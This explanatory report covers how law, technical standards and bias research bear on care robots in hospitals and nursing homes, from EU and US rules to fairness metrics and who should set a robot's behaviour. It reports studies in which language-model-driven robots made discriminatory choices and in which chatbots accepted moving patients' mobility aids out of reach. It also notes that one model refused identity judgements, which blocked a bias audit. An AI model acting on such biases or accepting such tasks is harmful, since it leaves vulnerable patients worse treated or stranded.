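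The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no hospital in the EU has to meet the high-risk rules for a robot.

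When the rules do apply, their effect will depend on what the robot is for:

- **A robot for diagnosing, monitoring or treating illness** is normally a medical device. Its AI is high-risk if the AI is itself the device or a safety component of it, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product.
- **A robot for fetching supplies** is normally machinery. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and left the European Commission to write similar requirements into machinery law.
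- **A robot that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or heartbeats** can fall under Annex III, which also covers the triage of emergency patients.
- **A robot that only chats and plays games** may escape the high-risk rules altogether, although it must still meet the Act's rules on transparency.

Whether medical device law applies to a robot depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that markets its robot as a treatment for anxiety is subject to that law, while a company that sells a very similar robot as a cheerful companion may not be, even though the two robots could affect a frightened child in much the same way.

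The European Commission wanted to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct rules too. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, writes that the Commission's wider proposal to simplify device law followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states' governments decided in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the Act. The Commission can still reduce some requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and must specify those cases by August 2027.

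The change for machinery is more controversial. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani, two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver gets no explanation and has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A hospital porter hit by a delivery robot could face the same problem. The case for the amendment is that machinery makers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules. It requires the Commission to provide a consistent level of protection by August 2028, and lets makers rely on the AI Act's technical standards until machinery law has AI standards of its own.

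Ståhl and Romani reply that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

The amendment also creates a gap for hospitals. The Commission must copy the AI Act's requirements on the maker's risk controls, data, records and incident reports into machinery law, but it does not have to copy the duties for deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital may therefore have to supervise a robot under the AI Act if the robot is a high-risk medical device, but not if it is machinery. Workplace safety law applies in both cases, but it protects staff better than patients.

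Much of a robot's everyday behaviour may fall outside these categories. The amendment defines a safety component as one that prevents or reduces risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Its preamble excludes AI used only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience. Software that stops a robot from hitting a walking frame clearly qualifies, but software that decides which patient the robot visits first probably does not, unless a delay could hurt someone, for example when it is carrying an urgent drug.

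A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The design-change condition will be hard to apply to robots that keep learning after the sale, because their behaviour may change a lot while the hardware stays the same.

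### What makers and hospitals will have to do

The maker of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and check its data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. These checks can require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity when testing whether a robot misunderstands one ethnic group more often than others. The European Union amendment allows the use of such information under strict conditions, including that no other data would be sufficient. It extends this permission to hospitals but explicitly does not require them to look for bias. A hospital that never checks may still break discrimination law if the robot treats patients unfairly.

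The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. A hospital must:

- use the robot according to the maker's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the robot, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines that term;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
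- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the robot at work.

The first duty gives the maker's choices legal weight. If the instructions require a robot's monitoring to stay on at all times, a ward that turns it off for a resident's privacy may be breaking the rules. This makes sense for a brake or an alarm, where ignoring the instructions can kill someone, but less sense when the instruction reflects the maker's view of how much monitoring is good for people.

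Workers also have firmer rights here than patients do. A hospital must tell staff about any high-risk system it uses at their workplace, and the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers further. The hospital has to tell patients about a system only if it falls under Annex III and makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

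Annex III also triggers a broader check, the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect and how it may harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to the supervising authority. The required items do not include consulting patients, although the Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups.

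A public hospital would have to assess how a robot that reads patients' emotions affects their rights. A robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device does not need this assessment, even if it repeatedly urges patients to take their medicine.

The robot "co-mediator" that Ronald Arkin proposed for people with Parkinson's disease would estimate the patient's shame and the carer's empathy. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Estimating the patient's shame might well be lawful, but if the carer is a nurse, estimating their empathy would need the exception, and it is doubtful that improving a nurse's bedside manner counts as a medical reason.

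Some duties already apply to ordinary robots. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that makers must design AI that interacts directly with people so that they know it is AI. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, as BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes, and deployers have separate duties when they use emotion recognition. But the rule does not require anyone to disclose that a human is answering, even though a child who talks to Robin may mistake a remote operator's replies for the robot's own.

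Hospitals must also help their staff understand the AI they use, but since the 2026 amendment, hospitals no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

Ordinary discrimination law applies whether or not a robot is high-risk. EU directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination based on race in healthcare and based on sex in services generally. Protection against discrimination based on age or disability in healthcare depends mainly on national law. The AI Act helps enforcement by letting equality bodies obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it. But someone, such as a deaf patient who cannot use a speech-only robot, will usually have to complain before anyone looks at those documents.

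### Rules in the United States and Japan

US law addresses discrimination by medical software more directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts both to find tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

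These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling left the duties on decision tools in place for the other protected characteristics.

The rule covers a robot that supports clinical decisions, for example by scoring patients' distress and telling nurses whom to see first, but not one that carries blankets. A robot that plays with children is harder to classify, and a hospital could reasonably argue that a play schedule is not clinical. The duty to look for risky tools is also weak because it depends on whether a tool uses inputs that measure a protected characteristic. A robot that never records age or ethnicity can still understand older people or people with strong accents less well. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but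 the hospital might not notice the problem.

The rule puts the responsibility on the hospital, which often can't inspect the software. This gives hospitals a reason to demand test results before they buy, though a small clinic has little power to insist on them.

US medical device law, like its European counterpart, depends heavily on intended use. In 2009, the Food and Drug Administration classified Paro, a robotic seal, as a class II medical device, a category for moderate-risk products. A toy seal sold only for fun would not need that status, even if it comforted people. The agency examines whether a device is safe and works for its stated purpose, but it does not decide whether a nursing home should give residents a robotic seal or more visits from people.

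Japan influences care robots more through funding than through prohibitions. Its economy and health ministries publish a list of priority areas for care technology, which guides public support for development. The first list, in 2012, concentrated on tasks such as lifting people and helping them walk and use the toilet. The version that took effect in April 2025 has nine areas, and the additions include support for people with dementia. The list affects which robots companies build, though it doesn't specify how those robots should behave. Choosing what to fund is also a choice about values, because a robot that helps a resident reach the toilet protects her independence in a way that one built to monitor her in bed does not.

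Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on guidance and cooperation and sets no penalties for companies that ignore its principles. This leaves makers freer to experiment than the EU's approach does, but gives residents less legal protection if an experiment goes badly. Japanese medical device, privacy and product safety laws still apply.

### What the technical standards ask for

Laws usually leave the engineering detail to technical standards. Three are especially relevant to care robots, and they do quite different jobs.

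**ISO 13482**, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. A maker identifies hazards, such as a collision, a fall or a wrong decision by the robot, and removes them through design where possible. The maker then adds protective measures, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, and warns users about the remaining risks.

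Such a standard can limit how hard a robot presses against someone, but many people worry about other kinds of harm. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women in computer science, and scholars of the history and philosophy of science. They worried mainly about psychological and emotional safety. One pointed out that a robot would not return a user's affection, and others feared that children would become too attached. Axelsson and colleagues note that ISO 13482 does not appear to address these harms and excludes robots that are medical devices. The participants were not patients, and most of those who reported their experience with social robots had little or none, so their worries are better evidence of what a standard should consider than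 of how often these harms occur.

**BS 8611**, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, comes closer to addressing those worries. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards, meaning possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm, just as they already look for physical hazards such as sharp edges. Ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy, over-reliance on the robot and making a machine seem human without good reason. Designers judge the risk from each hazard and consider how to reduce it.

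A maker following BS 8611 would examine features like Robin's character. Expper could give the good reason that a friendly voice calms children, although that reason would be weaker in a nursing home. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can ignore it and still sell the robot. A company that follows it still decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

IEEE 7000, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for finding and ranking values. It appeared in 2021 and became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in 2022. Designers could use the process for a robot that reminds care-home residents to take their pills, for example.

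1. The team describes the robot and its setting, and identifies everyone it may affect. In a dining room, this includes the residents at the next table and the nurse who used to bring the pills.
2. The team explores values from several ethical perspectives. It asks about benefits and harms, such as fewer missed doses and more embarrassment. It asks what the robot may do to people's character, for example whether nurses will become less attentive. It also asks about duties, such as confidentiality, and about the local culture.
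3. The team groups the answers under values such as health, privacy and attentiveness, then ranks the groups with the involvement of senior management.
4. The team turns the leading values into "ethical value requirements". One might be that bystanders must not learn what medicine a resident takes.
5. A risk analysis turns each requirement into features. The robot might come close and speak quietly, or send a silent signal to a wristband.

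The team records each step so that an outsider can trace a feature back to the value behind it. This is an advantage over a list of principles, because a buyer could find out why the robot whispers. Recording the steps also makes it harder for the team to overlook the neighbour at the next table.

However, the standard does not dictate how companies rank values. A company could follow every step and still put punctual medication above privacy and build a loud robot. Its management might also rank values with sales in mind. The developers of value-based engineering, a method based on IEEE 7000, try to counter this by asking companies to be willing to abandon a product whose ethical problems they can't solve. Few investors would welcome that willingness, and outsiders can't easily check it.

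Who sits on the committees matters because a standard can acquire legal force. A maker that follows a standard formally recognised under the AI Act is presumed to have complied with the corresponding legal duty. National standards bodies send experts to ISO's committees, and many of these experts work for manufacturers, testing companies or research institutes. The British Standards Institution said that scientists, academics, ethicists, philosophers and users wrote BS 8611. IEEE working groups are open to volunteers.

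A formally open standards process does little for a care-home resident. Work on IEEE 7000 took five years, and an employer with a commercial interest can pay someone to attend meetings for that long. Manufacturers know things that a good safety standard needs, such as how fast a loaded robot can stop, but they have no similar expertise on whether a resident should have to tell a robot "no" three times.

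### Choices left to makers and buyers

The table applies these rules to some of the choices that affect patients most.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What law and standards settle |
|---|---|---|
| How much force the robot may use in a collision | Maker | Product safety law and standards set limits |
| Whether people know they are dealing with AI | Maker | EU law requires the design to make this clear |
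| Whether a deaf patient can use the robot | Maker and buyer | US law requires hospitals to communicate effectively with disabled patients; in the EU, national law largely decides |
| Who learns that a patient refused medicine | Maker's default, then hospital policy | Privacy and confidentiality laws limit sharing, especially with relatives |
| How often the robot asks again | Maker's default, sometimes staff | A capable adult can generally refuse treatment, but no rule sets a number of reminders |
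| Whom the robot visits first | Staff, or the maker's software | Discrimination is unlawful; most other orders are allowed |
| Whether the robot sounds like a child | Maker | BS 8611 treats needless human likeness as a hazard, but is not binding |

The law is most specific about harms that are easy to measure and protections that patients already had before robots arrived. It is much vaguer about a robot's manner and persistence, which were among the things residents and staff cared about most in the nursing-home studies.

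There are good reasons not to regulate every setting. A legal limit of three reminders might suit a resident who is tired of the robot but fail one who forgot the first two. Palmer and Schwan similarly argue that building values into a product assumes one ranking of values will suit every place that uses it, which is unlikely. But when the law leaves a choice open, the maker often sets a default before anyone on the ward has a say. A maker could instead let staff adjust the number of reminders, the volume and the voice, while keeping the collision limits locked. Neither the AI Act nor the three standards specifically require makers to offer those options.

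## How can a robot treat patients unequally when nobody intended it?

A robot can treat patients unequally even if none of its settings mentions age, race or disability. The language model that produces its words may have picked up prejudices from its training text. Its microphone and camera may work worse for some voices, faces and bodies, and its ordinary pace and manner may suit a typical user but few others. Some patients may also have no access to a robot that would help them, or may get a robot when richer patients get a nurse. Researchers have measured prejudice in language models particularly often, partly because it is easy to do by changing a few words in a prompt and comparing the answers.

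### Prejudice in the language model

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested what would happen if developers let a language model choose a robot's behaviour and told the model who was there. They followed a method called SayCan, in which the model calculates how probable each action on a fixed list is as the end of a sentence, and the robot performs the most probable one. In one task, the sentence was about how far away a person would prefer the robot to stand, and the options were close, moderate and far. The team described the person in dozens of ways, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Other tasks were about what facial expression the robot should show someone, how far it should trust a co-worker, whose room was probably dirty, who posed a security risk, whom to rescue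 first and whom to ask for help.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that many robotics researchers had used, chose a sad face for blind and paralysed people and a happy or surprised one for almost everyone else. When pity was an option, it chose pity for blind people. It gave blind and paralysed people low trust as co-workers. It almost always assigned carrying a heavy box or cooking dinner to a non-disabled person over a disabled one, even if the disability was deafness. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose disgust for Iraqi, Muslim, Jewish and Christian people and sadness for old people. Black people were the only occupants whose rooms it rated more likely than not to be dirty.

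GPT-3.5's predictions also changed with wording. It predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani one. Both words refer to the same group, though many Romani people consider "gypsy" a slur. A nurse's choice of words could therefore change how a robot treats a patient.

However, both models tended to give low rescue priority to groups such as White and able-bodied people, which Azeem and colleagues regard as mostly positive because other groups face more danger in disasters.

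The team also asked four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, whether various tasks were acceptable. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of reach without permission. A hospital robot could do this while tidying a ward and leave a patient unable to get to the toilet.

Newer models show similar problems. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote 3,157 street scenes, varied only the description of the pedestrian, and had models decide whether a car should stop. A small version of Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the scene gave no gender, 61% of women and 10% of paralysed people. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed people and nearly everyone else, while GPT-4o's decisions mostly differed very little between groups. A delivery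 robot makes a similar decision whenever a wheelchair user crosses its path.

*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a robot that had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to either Tom, a 25-year-old Asian man, or Mary, a 55-year-old American woman. Their offices were equally far away, but over 100 runs, three OpenAI models consistently chose Mary. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because she seemed more experienced. The test used only this pair, so it can't show whether her age, gender or nationality made the difference, but Mary would end up with all the work. On a ward, a robot with the same bias could send every distressed relative to the oldest nurse.

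### Medical advice and appointments

Robots that answer patients' questions could also explain things better to some people than to others. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) used a small Llama model to generate 42,000 pieces of medical advice for 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups. Indigenous patients got longer and harder texts than White or Asian patients did. Advice for intersex patients scored 24.6 on a scale of US school grades, against 22.7 for women and 22.5 for men. School ends at grade 12, so by this measure hardly anyone got readable advice. The largest gaps roughly doubled when the study considered sex and ethnicity together. It did not check whether the advice was medically sound.

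In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven language models allocate appointments in English and Spanish. For each of 100 pairs of invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender (not transgender), each model had to choose one patient. The researchers presented every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, in case the order affected the choice. When they asked directly, every model's answer was that both patients deserved equal treatment.

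The models' choices were less equal. The OpenAI and Google models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexual infections and mental health. Most models gave cisgender patients more of the gynaecology and breast care appointments. The models had no evidence that transgender patients needed the extra mental health appointments, though offering them may look like a favour. A transgender man may need cervical screening as much as any woman, and a robot receptionist that worked this way could make him wait longer for it.

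The bias shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms. Robots that allocate appointments should therefore at least have clinical information.

### From text to robots

A hospital can't use the figures from these experiments to predict how often its own robot will discriminate. The experiments often give a model a label, such as "blind person", that a robot might never receive. They also test the model alone, while a real robot may have other software that blocks a bad choice. Most of the models are older or much smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, and OpenAI no longer offers the version of GPT-3.5 that Azeem and colleagues tested.

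But robots can learn about people's identities in many ways. Patients mention their religion or illness in conversation, and medical records list their age and sex. Image software may also identify such traits. When Yoldas and colleagues had a model describe 3,346 street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. A robot may also guess wrong, for example by inferring a patient's nationality from her skin colour.

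Speech can change a model's decisions too. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested six models on 170 clinical cases, first as text and then in 36 synthetic voices, asking whether the patient needed surgery. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 26.5% of the written cases but only 5.3% of the spoken ones. For another model, the figure rose from 53.9% to 88.8%. One model recommended surgery for 85.3% of cases in young voices but 73.5% of the same cases in old voices. A model that passes a fairness test on written cases could therefore still treat patients unequally when they speak to it.

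Models built for robots may also behave differently from general-purpose ones. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, compared Google's Gemini Robotics-ER with general-purpose models on real encounters between people and robots. Gemini Robotics-ER was better than GPT-4o-mini at judging errors and competence but worse at detailed social judgments. The models came from different families, so training for robots may not explain these differences.

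A bad result in a text test is a good reason not to put a model in a robot. But the test doesn't cover the voice, the camera or the ward, so the robot could still be unfair even if the model does well.

### Patients the robot hears or sees less well

Even if nobody intended to discriminate, a robot's software can recognize some people's speech, bodies or emotions less accurately than others'. In Tam and Chen's study, speech recognition got 8.9% of words wrong in older voices and 6.1% in younger ones, even though the researchers kept only the clearest of three recordings of each sentence. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people more often missed children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that reads emotions from faces could also misjudge people with Parkinson's disease, as human listeners do.

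Gaps between groups are not always large. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that models recognised what people were doing in videos about equally well across demographic groups, but they answered "standing" for 66% to 88% of the videos. A robot that labels nearly everyone as standing may treat all groups alike, but it will be bad at noticing falls.

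A serious gap between groups of patients can go unnoticed in an overall error rate. In an invented example, a robot asks 1,000 patients whether they are in pain. It mishears 5% of the 800 patients whose accent is common in its training data and 20% of the other 200. That makes 40 errors in each group and an overall error rate of 8%. Half the errors therefore affect the fifth of patients who have the less common accent.

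The error-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates, here 15 percentage points. The overall rate hides this gap because the larger group counts for four times as much. Suppose the maker can halve the errors in only one group. Either choice prevents 20 errors and lowers the overall rate to 6%, so a maker that looked only at that rate would have no reason to prefer either. But halving errors in the larger group widens the gap to 17.5 points, while halving them in the smaller group narrows it to 5.

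Now suppose that age matters too:

| Patients | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, common accent | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Older, common accent | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Younger, less common accent | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Older, less common accent | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

If the maker tests by accent alone, the worst error rate it finds is 20%. If it tests by age alone, it finds error rates of 14% for older patients and 6% for younger ones. The maker has to test accent and age together to discover that the robot mishears half of the older patients with the less common accent. Real models can behave like this. When Azeem and colleagues tested Mistral, the model assigned a probability of about 20% to a dirty room for a White autistic man and 50% for a Black autistic man.

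Small groups are hard to test. A pilot with 100 patients would include only about five from the worst-affected group, too few to measure the error rate for that group reliably. The maker would have to deliberately recruit more of these patients.

### Defaults that suit most people

Sometimes a robot works as its designers planned but disadvantages patients they didn't plan for. For example, a robot that waits three seconds for an answer may suit most patients but cut off someone whose speech is slow after a stroke, which could be indirect discrimination.

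Choosing whom to help first also involves defaults. Ng and Kasneci (2026) collected 57,600 such decisions from four language models in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. The care scenarios included therapy for three residents with dementia or for one, comfort for a distressed child or a grandparent, and rehabilitation for a chief executive or a homeless patient. They ran the scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, each paired with a country, and compared the results with a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

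In nearly half of the tests that made the model choose between a larger and a smaller group, it gave the same answers for all four countries, usually because it always chose the larger group. Helping three people before one is easy to defend once, but if a care-home robot does so every afternoon, a resident who needs individual attention may never get any.

The defaults can also change with the setting. GPT-4o always chose the homeless patient over the chief executive in 9 of 16 care tests, but it always chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveller in 14 of 16 ticket-desk tests. A hospital that used the same model for therapy and reception might get opposite policies without knowing it.

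### Choosing a fairness measure

A hospital that finds a gap still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. Under the needs-based definition of fairness that Abbo and colleagues adopted, for example, a gap could be fair if some disabled patients needed more of the robot's time.

Different measures of fairness can also conflict. In another invented case, a robot listens for pain among 100 older patients and 100 younger patients. Fifty of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones are in pain. In both groups, the robot detects 90% of the patients in pain and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others.

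- **Missed pain** is equal, because the robot misses 10% of the people in pain in each group.
- **Nurse visits** are unequal, because the robot calls a nurse to 50 older patients (45 in pain and 5 not) and 26 younger ones (18 in pain and 8 not).
- **Reliable alarms** are unequal too, because 90% of the alarms for older patients are right but only 69% of those for younger patients.

Even a perfect robot would send nurses to 50 older and 20 younger patients. To give both groups equal visits, the ward would have to ignore people in pain or send nurses to people who feel fine. The ward could make alarms for younger patients more reliable by setting a stricter threshold for them, but then the robot would miss more of their pain. A patient in pain will probably care most about missed cases, while an overworked nurse may care more about false alarms. The ward can calculate how many of each to expect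 at a given threshold, but someone has to decide whose concerns matter more.

A maker can also close a gap without helping anyone. In the first pain example, it could make the error rates equal by letting the robot mishear 20% of patients in every group, which would raise the number of errors from 80 to 200.

Matching public opinion is another possible standard, and Ng and Kasneci used it to test whether models distinguish between cultures. But every country in their comparison leaned somewhat towards sparing people of higher status, so a robot that followed public opinion would lean towards the chief executive, which most hospitals would consider unjust. Ng and Kasneci say their benchmark describes preferences rather than prescribing them, and they want audits like theirs to be used alongside protections for people's rights.

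### How well the remedies work

More diverse training data should help a robot understand people whose accents it has rarely heard, but it may not reduce prejudice, because a larger collection of text can also contain more prejudiced writing. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which larger datasets made models more offensive. They also found that more specific descriptions of people could produce worse results, so a robot that lets patients describe themselves precisely may treat some of them worse than one given less detail.

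Another approach is to withhold identity from the model. Liu and colleagues randomly altered Tom's and Mary's age, gender and race before the model saw them. They measured unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's expected workloads. If Mary gets 75 documents and Tom 25, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1, while equal workloads score 0. All the models they tested divided the work more evenly as they added more randomness. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the amount of randomness sets an upper limit on the score.

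A robot can give two people equal total workloads and still treat them differently each time, for example by taking every maternity document to Mary and every sick-leave document to Tom. In the same study, Liu and colleagues therefore also compare workloads separately for each kind of document.

Withholding a patient's identity can deprive a robot of information it needs. It needs to know that a patient is deaf, and a clinical decision may depend on age or sex. Withholding identity also works better for a written record than for a conversation, since a voice can reveal a patient's age and gender even if the record doesn't. Yoldas and colleagues found that models generally stopped more often for pedestrians without a stated identity, but Mistral stopped less often when the scene left out gender. They suggest filtering as a remedy but did not test it.

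Asking a model to explain its answers gives mixed results. In Tam and Chen's study, having the models diagnose the patient before deciding on surgery removed the gender gaps, but five of the six models still made significantly different recommendations for old and young voices. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, explanations narrowed the gap in gynaecology for some models but worsened the imbalance in mental health appointments. Ng and Kasneci found that examples of how views differ within a country improved results most consistently, while instructions to reason step by step could make them worse.

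Testing each group separately shows what needs fixing, but doesn't fix it. Participants in Axelsson and colleagues' workshops asked for robots to be tested on a diverse range of people. Hospitals should not limit such tests to race and gender. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of models that process images, found that a person's visible age and body type affected the models' judgments more often than ethnicity or gender did. In *FairLens* (2026), the rate of biased answers about healthcare averaged 8.8% for older people and 5.5% for younger ones, while racial groups differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

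Some safeguards hinder testing. GPT-4o refused to guess pedestrians' ethnicity or gender from images, which may protect privacy but prevented Yoldas and colleagues from including it in that part of their audit. Testing also has to continue after a robot is bought, because patients, software and noise on the ward all change. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which developers at each stage tended to regard bias as someone else's responsibility. A contract that names who runs the tests and who pays for repairs would make it harder to pass that responsibility on.

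The last remedy is a human fallback, such as a nurse who takes over when the robot fails to understand someone. These audits tested models without one, so they can't show how much harm it would prevent. It would work well when the robot detects that it has not understood. A robot that mistakes "more pain" for "no pain" with high confidence will not call anyone, so patients also need a way to reach a nurse themselves. People have biases too. One American study that Yoldas and colleagues cite found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White ones for human drivers to let them cross. If the robot hands over the same patients every time, those patients may wait longest for help, so the ward should track waiting times as well as errors.

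### Who gets a robot and who gets a person

Even a robot that works equally well for everyone can be unfair if only some people can use it. Mario Kropf, an ethicist at the University of Graz, argues for broadly equal access in *Mental Health, AI-based Care Robots and Fair Access to Healthcare* (2025). He reasons that people need mental health to pursue almost anything else they value, so access to care that supports it should not depend on wealth. Some studies suggest that social robots reduce loneliness and improve wellbeing. If they do, a care home would need a good reason to refuse one to a resident who wants it. Kropf therefore includes robots in adequate basic care, which covers more than treating illness.

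Kropf would let residents' preferences guide who uses the robot, rather than give strict priority to those who seem neediest. He imagines a home where Stefan is the most active of ten residents and so has the weakest claim to the robot. Then ten more people arrive, including Laura, who is even more active. Stefan's claim becomes stronger although nothing about him has changed. Kropf adds that robots such as Pepper mostly talk and entertain, so they are not especially able to help residents who need lifting or washing.

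The story about Stefan shows that ranking residents against each other is unreliable, but a home could assess need in other ways, such as by asking who has had no visitors this week. Preferences also don't settle who gets the robot when 30 residents want it on the same afternoon, and some people with advanced dementia cannot easily express one. Kropf's approach works best when there are enough robots for everyone who wants one.

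A different worry is that poorer patients will get robots while richer ones get people. Kropf's scheme could allow this, because it lets people buy more than basic care if they can afford it. If a robot counted as adequate company, human company could become an extra that patients have to pay for.

The main reply is that many people now get no help at all. Kropf notes that many do not receive the mental health care they need, and he thinks robots could provide some of it. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone may well be better off with a robot that talks to her, even if human company would be better. Kropf acknowledges that most studies have been short, so nobody knows how much of the benefit will last once the novelty wears off.

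The reply is convincing when the robot adds to existing care, but much weaker when a care home buys a robot and then cuts the job of the person who ran the afternoon activities. The poorest places may not get robots either, since they are expensive and need reliable power, maintenance and skilled staff. Robots also don't always free up staff to spend time with residents. Azeem and colleagues cite research on elder care in which robots meant to reduce care workers' workload increased it. A care home could record how much time staff spend with each resident before and after the robot arrives, to see whether that time falls and whether it falls further for residents on public funding than for those who pay their own fees.

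## Who ought to decide: developers, institutions, society or users?

A robot could treat all patients equally and still treat them in a way they would reject. Developers, hospitals, the public and patients each have some claim to decide how the robot behaves, and their claims are easier to compare in a single case.

Suppose Helen, who is 74, is in hospital with heart failure. Late in the afternoon, a robot reminds her to take the day's second water tablet, which clears fluid from her body. She refuses because yesterday's tablet had her getting up half the night, and she has barely slept since Sunday. She knows that fluid could build up in her lungs if she skips it, and her doctors are certain she can make this decision herself. The robot could say nothing more, try to persuade her, or tell a nurse.

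Helen is generally entitled to refuse, and the experiments on forced medication suggest that most people would not want a robot to override her. But people who agree on that can still disagree about which of its three options the robot should take. If it stays silent, she gets her rest, but nobody may notice the missed tablet until she is short of breath. Trying to persuade her might correct a misunderstanding or just wear her down when she is tired. A nurse could offer her the tablet earlier tomorrow, but Helen may not want that visit either. Somebody has to choose between these options before the robot reaches her bed, even if the choice is to let Helen decide.

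### Developers and ethicists

The maker knows the robot best, including whether the software can distinguish "not now" from "no" and how often the language model produces false medical claims when a patient argues with it. It can test a rule on many wards and correct a mistake in every robot at once, whereas a hospital that changed the software itself might break something it didn't understand. The maker is also an identifiable company that regulators can fine and patients can sue. Ethicists can often see that two instructions conflict, such as "respect her choice" and "keep her safe", before the conflict affects a patient.

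The maker cannot learn from any of this how much a night's sleep is worth to Helen. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, observes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that if one person builds an AI and chooses its ethics alone, nobody else's values count. He adds that AI developers are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. A small group with similar lives can easily overlook the same things. Healthy engineers in their thirties, for example, might not consider that a water tablet can ruin a night's sleep.

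Training in ethics doesn't remove the problem. Baum points out that philosophers sometimes follow an argument to a conclusion most people find absurd or dangerous, and cites David Benatar's view that it is wrong to have children. Philosophers are also unelected. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* describes a "democratic challenge" to anyone who builds morality into objects, because guiding people's behaviour through their surroundings interferes with their freedom, possibly without their noticing.

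Accountability can also distort the maker's choices. If a company could be sued when Helen collapses but not when she feels spied on, it has a reason to make its robots report every refusal.

Developers can reply that a robot has to leave the factory with some settings. Baum agrees that designers cannot avoid ethical choices, because even if they want the machine to learn its values from other people, they must decide whom it learns from and how. This is a good reason for developers to make some decisions and be open about them, but not for them to make Helen's. They can build a robot capable of all three responses and leave the choice to someone closer to her.

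### Hospitals and care homes

The hospital is responsible for Helen's care whether or not it uses robots. Her nurses need to know which doses she has missed. If the robot kept her refusal secret, a doctor who saw that the fluid had not cleared might double the dose of a tablet she never took. Nurses and doctors also answer to professional bodies that can stop them from practising. The hospital also knows things about the ward that a distant maker does not, such as how many nurses are on duty at night.

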